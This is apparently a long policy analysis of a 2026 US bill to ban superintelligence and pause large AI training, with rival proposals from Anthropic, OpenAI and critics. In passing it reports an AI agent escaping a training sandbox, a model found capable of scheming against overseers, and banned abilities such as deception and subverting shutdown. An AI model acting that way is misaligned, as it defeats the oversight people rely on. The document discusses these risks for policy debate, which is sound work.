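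To enforce the American bill's permanent ban, the government would have to prove what a system was capable of, and directly testing whether it could destroy humanity would be too dangerous. The bill also sets a measurable limit of 10^25 operations, but uses it for the temporary pause. The draft treaty avoids this problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI development without permission from an international agency is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then only has to show that the developer broke a limit.

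### The six precursor abilities

The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the definition, which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and a company's purely internal use would count as deployment.

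Reason names the first two of the following abilities, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names the other three:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth is probably resisting shutdown, because Sanders's office said in the September announcement that the ban would extend to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands".

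Roll Call reports that Casar himself drew attention to the bill's ban on systems with precursor characteristics, and Reason describes the clause the same way. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which sounds milder than a ban.

Reason's main objection is that the list already describes today's models. When the sponsors released the text, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list, so if the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw the leading models now in use.

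A court might not accept a company's own claims, since a press release is weak evidence of what a model can do. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also bans the capacity to "automate" research, and it doesn't qualify that term. A model that runs experiments unattended overnight has surely automated some of the researchers' work.

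A more precise definition is possible. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI set its highest risk level for self-improvement at the point where AI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. Someone could measure that, at least roughly, and doubling the pace would fall short of it. Any number would be clearer to developers than "greatly", though Congress might prefer a lower one than OpenAI's, because the companies have an interest in setting such thresholds high.

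The other abilities raise the same problem of degree. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, took a model they used to find new drugs and changed it to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The model was tiny compared with a chatbot, yet it could plainly help someone design a chemical weapon. Roll Call reports that Casar is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" and says the bill would not pause all AI. He is right about the pause, which applies only to very large systems, but the precursor ban, as Reason describes it, has no minimum size. The knowledge that makes a model good at designing medicines also makes it useful for designing poisons.

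Deception is even harder to use as a test. Cicero, a program that Meta's researchers built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, sometimes misled human players about its plans. Bluffing in a board game is not much of a step towards superintelligence. The sponsors presumably mean a model that hides its abilities or intentions from the people testing it, but they didn't specify that.

The sponsors have a good reason to ban abilities as well as harmful acts. If a model can break out of a company's computers, acting only after it escapes is too late, because prosecuting the company won't bring the model back. Drug regulators also act before anyone is hurt, but they specify the trials a medicine has to pass, while the bill specifies no tests for the abilities it lists. The new department could write a test for each ability, but until it did, developers would have to guess whether their models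 were banned.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then does the same, would be a priority in the new Congress. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason observes that the September bill uses the term once and never defines it, so the shorter bill would still need a definition.

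### Training compute and the 10^25 line

The pause avoids most of these arguments about ability by using a number, 10^25 operations, which Stan takes from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

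training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters once the correct answer is known takes about four more.

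Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is a little under two-thirds of the threshold, so the pause would not apply. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Meta released both models in 2024, and anyone can download them. The table adds a third model from the same year, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

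| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Would the pause cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

Crossing the line of 10^25 operations is no longer very expensive. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so ten thousand of them would reach the line in about a month. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost around $14 million, which many companies and some universities could afford.

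OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model above the threshold. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30, from 12 developers. It found that companies had announced about two a month during 2024. If they have kept up that pace, the total is now above 60. Nobody has an exact count, because many companies no longer publish the size of their models or training data. The leading models far exceed the threshold. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the threshold.

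The European Union's AI Act uses the same number, but a company that crosses it takes on extra duties, while under the Sanders bill it would have to stop. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models that are.

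That difference affects how much it matters that compute is a poor proxy for danger. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, but DeepSeek reported better results on most standard tests. The model saved compute by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. (Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly suggest that the pause covered it.) Developers also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take about an eighth as many two years later, and the pause would not apply to the newer model.

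Companies can also improve a model with little extra training by letting it work longer on each question. Or they can train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on much of the larger model's skill for a fraction of the compute. A pause of several years would push engineers towards these methods, and the models just below the threshold would keep improving.

Even so, compute has an advantage over ability, because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, while nobody can run a safety test on a model that doesn't exist yet. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI governance, argued in 2024 that compute works best as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. The European law uses it that way. For a short pause, a limit that is easy to check is probably better than a more precise one that can't be checked, but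 the imprecision becomes a bigger problem the longer the pause lasts.

### Models already in use

The pause applies to development, so a company could keep selling a model it had finished before the law took effect. But developers usually keep training finished models to correct faults, teach them about recent events and make them refuse new kinds of dangerous request. If all further training of a model above the threshold counts as development, the pause would also block safety fixes, but if none does, companies could keep improving their old models through updates.

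The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines address a similar question. They treat a company that modifies another company's model as the developer of a new one only if the changes use more than a third of the compute used for the original. A rule like that would let a company fix an existing model during the pause but not substantially retrain it.

The precursor ban is a greater threat to existing models because it covers possession. Thousands of people have downloaded Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta cannot take those copies back. In December 2024, Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that this model was capable of scheming against its overseers in artificial scenarios. If that is enough to show a capacity to deceive humans, anyone with a copy would possess a banned system. The prohibition that Reason describes makes no exception for hobbyists,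 though it is hard to believe that Sanders wants to prosecute them for owning a model from 2024.

The bill may let a company modify an existing model to comply instead of deleting it. Sanders and Casar say the new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. Researchers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but they have struggled to remove the underlying knowledge so that a little further training cannot restore it. The ban covers what a model is able to do, and a model that refuses to design a nerve agent may still be able to design one.

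### The department that would end the pause

The pause would start at once and, Stan reports, end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in September that the pause would last until Congress established safety rules. Under the terms Stan describes, officials would decide when work could resume, without another vote in Congress.

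The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have a secretary in the president's Cabinet and an advisory board of outside experts. It would monitor frontier systems from development onwards, enforce the ban, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

A charter is the legal document that creates a corporation. American companies normally get theirs from a state, most often Delaware, which requires them to say little about what they plan to do. Banks are the best-known exception, because many hold a national charter from a federal regulator that can examine their books and close them down. The bill would put AI companies in a similar position. Sanders has favoured federal charters for years, and proposed them for all large corporations during his 2020 presidential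 campaign.

A chartered company would then need permission for each project. Roll Call reports that it would submit a plan before starting development and get final approval before releasing the system to the public. Requiring a plan before development is unusual and probably the more valuable step. If a regulator sees a model only when it is ready for sale, the company may already have used it internally for months, including to build its successor. But a plan submitted before training can only predict what the model will be able to do, and developers' predictions have often been wrong, so the department would need to keep testing the model during development.

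The two conditions for ending the pause have no deadline, and both will take a long time to meet. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open and another eighteen months to issue its main rules on mortgage lending. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months in 2003, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies and their staff. A department for AI would have to recruit specialists whom private companies pay several times a government salary. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average to complete.

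"Fully staffed" is the worse of the two conditions. Large government departments almost always have vacancies, so an opponent of AI could argue in court that the pause should continue because a few jobs were unfilled. A president could also prolong the pause indefinitely by doing nothing, since without a secretary and staff the department would never issue the rules. A president who wanted AI development to resume would have to build up an agency that he might well despise, though he could hire quickly and publish a few pages of weak rules.

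Congress could reduce these problems by replacing "fully staffed" with a minimum set of posts, and by requiring a vote to extend the pause after, say, two years. The sponsors would probably object, with some reason, that a fixed date encourages companies to wait out the pause and lobby against strict rules. But the present wording leaves the length of the pause to chance and to whoever is president. It also weakens the best argument for a pause, which is that people can end it once they know more.

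Some people who share the sponsors' fears have not backed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the two men "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar rejects voluntary commitments, arguing that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair reply to people who want no law, but it doesn't address calls for a law with clearer definitions and an end date.

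The bill also has some support inside the companies it would restrict. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, as saying that a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". His endorsement is more cautious than the bill, which would make the ban permanent.

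### Prison and the corporate death penalty

A person who breaks the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The government would dissolve a company that breaks either one, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Sanders and Casar, the penalties would also apply to attempts to violate or circumvent the law.

The sponsors describe the prison term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which is roughly right. Helping a foreign terrorist group's nuclear weapons programme carries up to 20 years, but a person who builds an atomic weapon without authorisation faces at least 25 years and possibly life. The larger difference is that AI developers, unlike people who build atomic bombs, may commit the crime without knowing it, because they regularly discover abilities in a finished model that they did not plan or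 expect.

Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway. An engineer who trains a more capable model knows that it may be better at hacking or deception than the last one. If it is, a prosecutor could argue that the engineer knew the risk and took it. On that reading, nearly every attempt to train a leading model would carry a risk of prison.

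The sponsors could reply that this is what they want. No company intends to lose control of its AI, so a law against doing it on purpose would never lead to a conviction. Sanders also complains that executives warn of catastrophe and carry on, and "reckless" describes that behaviour. But a recklessness standard needs a clear definition of what people must not risk, and the bill's list of abilities doesn't provide one.

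The Constitution may require more clarity too. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had no reliable way to decide which crimes those were. A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence could be challenged on the same ground. The government would have a better chance of defending the ban if it relied on the six listed abilities, and better still if the department had first published a test for each. The compute threshold should easily survive a vagueness challenge, because a developer can calculate whether a model exceeds it.

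Dissolving a company is hard to undo if the government turns out to be wrong. In June 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice over its work for the energy company Enron. The firm soon collapsed, and most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, when almost nothing was left of the firm. Prosecutors became more reluctant to charge large companies afterwards. The threat of dissolution might deter AI companies, but they could reasonably doubt that any government would dissolve a business whose software runs in hospitals and banks. Suspending a charter or shutting down a particular model would be a more believable threat for all but the worst violations.

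### The duty to seek international agreements

The bill would make it national policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, since an American law cannot stop a laboratory in Shanghai or London from building it. Sanders and Casar list international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls as ways to do this. Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department to pursue agreements on a ban.

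The requirement that the president seek an international agreement is the weakest obligation in the bill, because Congress can't make him negotiate well or make another government sign. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Export controls are more practical, since the US government already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and could tighten those limits without other countries' consent.

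The ban and the pause would bind American developers from the start, even if the talks failed or never began.

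## The main opposing views

President Trump, the think tank ITIF and some researchers reject the idea that Congress must slow AI down to save humanity. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI accept that AI needs limits and have asked for rules, but they don't want a general halt or a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders is arguing with both groups, and a good answer to Trump does little to answer Anthropic's chief executive, who already agrees with much of what Sanders says.

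### Trump and the race to win superintelligence

Trump described AI as a race when he addressed the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said, according to Roll Call, adding that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. He again rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. He wants to rename AI "superintelligence" because he thinks "artificial" suggests something fake, and he now uses the word for the whole field, although it is also the name of what Sanders wants to ban.

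A serious argument against stopping AI development is that another country could build superintelligence first. If such a system would let its owner outplan every rival army and outinvent every rival company, coming second might be worth nothing. Sanders's own warnings about the technology's power strengthen this argument. But it assumes that the winner can control what it has built, and Sanders's central claim is that nobody knows how to do that. If he is right, a superintelligence built in the United States would be no safer for Americans than one built in China.

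The Trump administration has held this view since its first weeks. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

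The administration's record is less one-sided than its rhetoric, though. The 2025 plan recommended federal investment in research on how to understand and control AI systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He also says that its Accord on Super Intelligence urged something close to his own proposal that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The work on a hotline suggests that the administration considers the dangers real, and it seems willing to accept safety measures as long as they don't hold American companies back.

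Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Sanders's reply that Trump "has very little understanding of what this issue is about" and is "mainly concerned about the economic implications of a slowdown". The economic motive is plausible. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, and no president wants to lose that growth. Even if Trump has this motive, he could still be right about the race.

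Sanders's more substantial answer concerns China. He said that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", was smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that "we can do that again now". When Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty in 1987, both countries had long had nuclear weapons and knew what they could do. Sanders is asking Trump to negotiate over a technology that neither the US nor China has yet, in a race that Trump expects to win.

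### What a ban would give up

Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, said that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake". He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that a ban therefore makes no sense when Congress is worried about affordability. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development, with more support from Congress. He also thinks a ban would give China an advantage without removing the danger. ITIF's funders have included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all stand to lose from the bill, so his claims need checking.

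Amodei makes the case for AI's benefits more vividly than Castro does, even though he wants to slow its development. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Anyone who dies during a pause from a disease that AI would otherwise have cured in time is in the same position as his father. Legislators can easily forget these people because nobody knows who they are.

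AI has already produced remarkable results. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof threw mathematics into disarray. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative AI to design two antibiotics that worked in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and one against MRSA. A study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents found that those with an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour.

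Sanders's pause would probably have prevented the Riemann proof, which surely needed a model above 10^25 operations. It would not have affected the antibiotics or the support assistant, because their models were far below that threshold. A good deal of useful AI is small and specialised, so a pause would mainly delay what only the next generation of large models can do.

Castro says that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the most dire risks "remain speculative". This comparison is lopsided because he weighs the benefits of today's models against the risks of future ones, and people could keep using today's models during a pause. He should compare the cures that future models might find with the harm they might cause, both of which are speculative.

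The promise of lower living costs is the weakest part of his case. Families spend most of their money on housing, transport, food and health care, and using AI to speed up customer support doesn't lower their rent. Data centres have also raised electricity bills in parts of the country.

Castro's argument against the permanent ban is stronger. He calls the bill "a sweeping ban on future advances". The bill's list of banned precursor abilities is broad enough to cover most future frontier models, so the phrase fits better than it would for a ban on superintelligence alone. That part of the ban has no end date either, so patients could lose some cures for good instead of waiting a few years for them.

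### Doubts that AI could kill everyone

Castro gives no reason for calling the worst risks speculative, but some researchers do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a careful argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a system can be very good at solving problems and still be unable to do much, because people decide which accounts it can use, which machines it can run and whose approval it needs. Companies have commercial reasons to keep those permissions tight until a system has proved reliable. Stories of a sudden AI takeover therefore leave out the years it would take for people to give a system that much power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because institutions such as hospitals and banks change slowly.

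Their policy conclusion directly opposes Sanders's. Since nobody can estimate the chance of extinction with any confidence, they prefer measures that would help in many possible futures, such as stronger computer security and better incident reporting. They think confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies would make matters worse by concentrating power and leaving society dependent on a handful of systems. Sanders should take this seriously, given how much he worries about concentrated power. His bill would require companies to get a federal charter to build advanced AI, and the largest ones would find it easiest to get.

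Their argument assumes that people can enforce the limits they set, and events this year have cast doubt on that. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an AI agent escaped in September from a sandbox, a closed-off environment for training, and that OpenAI responded by temporarily halting the training and testing of its strongest models. One escape is far from seizing a country, but it shows that permissions do not always limit what these systems do.

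Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued that language models lack lasting memory, real reasoning and any grasp of the physical world, and that they are less intelligent than a house cat. The claim about reasoning has aged badly, since a model could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without reasoning. His point about the physical world may hold up better, though an AI doesn't need to grasp the physical world to break into a power station's computers. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI, so he now has a financial interest in language models being a dead end.

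Other critics object to the political effects of talk of extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter ignored harms AI companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the theft of data. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further in *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that predictions of doom and paradise both exaggerate what AI can do, which helps to sell it. These critics want more regulation of AI companies and share Sanders's suspicion of the owners, and they reject only the reason he now puts first, the risk of extinction.

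Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it doesn't settle whether the same is true in Congress, where time is short and one bill can crowd out another. Critics can cite Sanders's August letter to the AI companies, which left out jobs.

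In the December speech, Giella reports, Sanders said he understood that some people would call him "an alarmist and anti-innovation, anti-progress". His answer, that he would "rather be safe than sorry", works against critics who admit some doubt about the danger, but not against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the precaution itself would be dangerous.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

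Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November, two days before Sanders spoke. He agrees with Sanders that AI could escape human control and that companies must slow down. But he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build it safely.

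His disagreement with Sanders starts with how he thinks about risk. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

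He proposes a federal law with five main parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.
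5. The government would pace the frontier by holding back models that reached certain levels of ability until safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei also proposes that the government should be able to block a model's release and its internal training or use if the model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He thinks states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

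Amodei's plan is closer to Sanders's bill than either man's language suggests, because both would let the federal government stop a company from training a model, even one it never meant to sell. Sanders's bill would halt work above 10^25 operations when it took effect and require companies to get approval to resume, while Amodei's plan would let work continue unless the government found a reason to block it. Only Sanders's bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence.

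The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, which could make each generation of AI arrive sooner than the last. Casar wants to ban this process in his "skinny bill". With a compulsory wait, each cycle would last at least as long as the wait, however capable the models become. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four cycles a year.

Anthropic has begun with a much smaller measure. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. That wait hardly limits the pace, since it still allows up to 26 cycles a year.

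Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it does what its makers intend. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. He considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

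The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This supports the case for slowing down, though the number of issues is alarming for a company that was about to train a stronger model.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time these measures would gain. Their estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. For the first row, they generously assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

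| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei recommends for the law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

They estimate that the six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although they suspect the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

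In September, Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

Anthropic's finances may explain part of the gap between what Amodei recommends and what he does. The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November, and they fell below their offer price the week before his essay. The Straits Times takes the short wait as a sign that investors are pressing the company to keep releasing models. A permanent ban on superintelligence would also limit how much those shares could be worth. Amodei's own proposals would cost Anthropic money too, but a small competitor would find it harder to pay for audits and resident evaluators.

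### OpenAI's moving limits

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day as Amodei. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. But they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

They want AI companies to agree on two principles. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes the first as "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold of ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

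Altman and Brockman want limits because, even if researchers align AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They concede more to Sanders than Amodei does, since he thinks careful engineering can make the danger very small, while they accept that some systems might be too clever to control no matter how well they are built.

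To measure progress towards a limit, they suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random from eight options. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Constantin reports that OpenAI calls the measure its "closest approximation of model IQ".

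Companies can easily compute perplexity and compare results if they all use the same text, but it is a poor way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which could do little else better than they could. Companies can also make a model far more capable by training it to work through problems step by step, without necessarily improving its perplexity on ordinary text, and a limit on perplexity alone would not prevent this.

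The larger problem is that the proposal has no first limit. Altman and Brockman say only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they don't say who would check that companies obey the rules, or what would happen to one that broke them. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a duty to prove that safeguards work could become a real restriction if somebody enforced it, though for now nobody would.

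Sanders would set a permanent limit in federal law and imprison anyone who broke it. OpenAI would have companies agree on a limit that changes over time, and would allow superintelligence so long as it didn't get too far ahead of people. Both agree that companies need common rules. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and rules that also bound its rivals would reduce that disadvantage in a future pause.

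Brockman's political donations cast some doubt on his appeal for shared limits. In 2025, he and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main political fund supporting Trump, who opposes binding limits. He is also a major backer of Leading the Future, a fund that campaigns against strict AI laws. He may have changed his mind since, but a sceptic could reasonably wait to see whom he funds next before accepting that he has.

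### The Alliance for Secure AI's middle course

Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, which does not sell AI models, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted a "more measured approach". Roll Call reports that Steinhauser had already called in early September for Trump and Xi Jinping to make an "enforceable, verifiable" deal that would "end the reckless competition". Sanders also wants an agreement with China, but his bill would stop American companies without waiting for one and would ban superintelligence outright.

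Steinhauser is a Republican strategist who managed Senator John Cornyn's 2014 re-election campaign. He would find it difficult to persuade conservatives to support a bill by Sanders, the Senate's best-known socialist, even if he agreed with all of it. His politics may also make him useful to Sanders, since he can talk about the dangers of superintelligence to people who would not listen to Sanders.

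### Why Sanders and Casar don't trust promises

Sanders and Casar's main answer to the companies is that nobody should rely on them to restrain themselves. Sanders told reporters in September that if AI leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar rejects voluntary commitments because, he says, no other industry sets its own tolerance for risk.

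Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is good evidence for Casar's view. Amodei thinks the right period is 60 to 90 days, but he chose one less than a quarter as long when the decision was his. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped the central pledge of its safety policy, which was not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards already in place. Its leaders argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors carried on. They may well have been right, but their argument also supports having a law.

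Casar exaggerates a little about other industries, since the Federal Aviation Administration has long let Boeing's own employees certify much of the company's work. But Congress tightened the rules on that arrangement after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, so the exception helps his argument more than it hurts it.

His objection doesn't apply to Amodei's proposed law, because that law would be compulsory. To answer Amodei, Sanders and Casar need to show that going slowly under supervision would not be safe enough. Lifland comes closer to showing this than they do. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would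 resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. His position supports Sanders's pause but not a permanent ban.

Sanders and Casar have political interests of their own. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Curi reports that a pause and a ban on superintelligence are gaining support among rising progressives, including Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan. Gioino notes that Sanders is set to lead the Senate's HELP Committee again in January, which would let him hold hearings on AI and remain prominent in the debate.

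Some of the bill's supporters have an incentive to oppose it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, endorsed the bill even though it could dissolve OpenAI if the company broke the law. Cappelletti quotes him as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

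## What the experts he cited have said about human extinction

Sanders mostly quoted the experts accurately, but he made them sound more certain and more united than they are. According to Curi, his prepared remarks cited Hinton and Bengio on the risk of human extinction, but cited Amodei, Elon Musk, Alexandr Wang of Meta, Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board and "more than 1,000 scientists" on a different danger, that people could lose control of AI. Losing control might lead to extinction, but it might also leave people alive and powerless.

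### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, did much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He was on the programme for a briefing that Sanders arranged in September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026).

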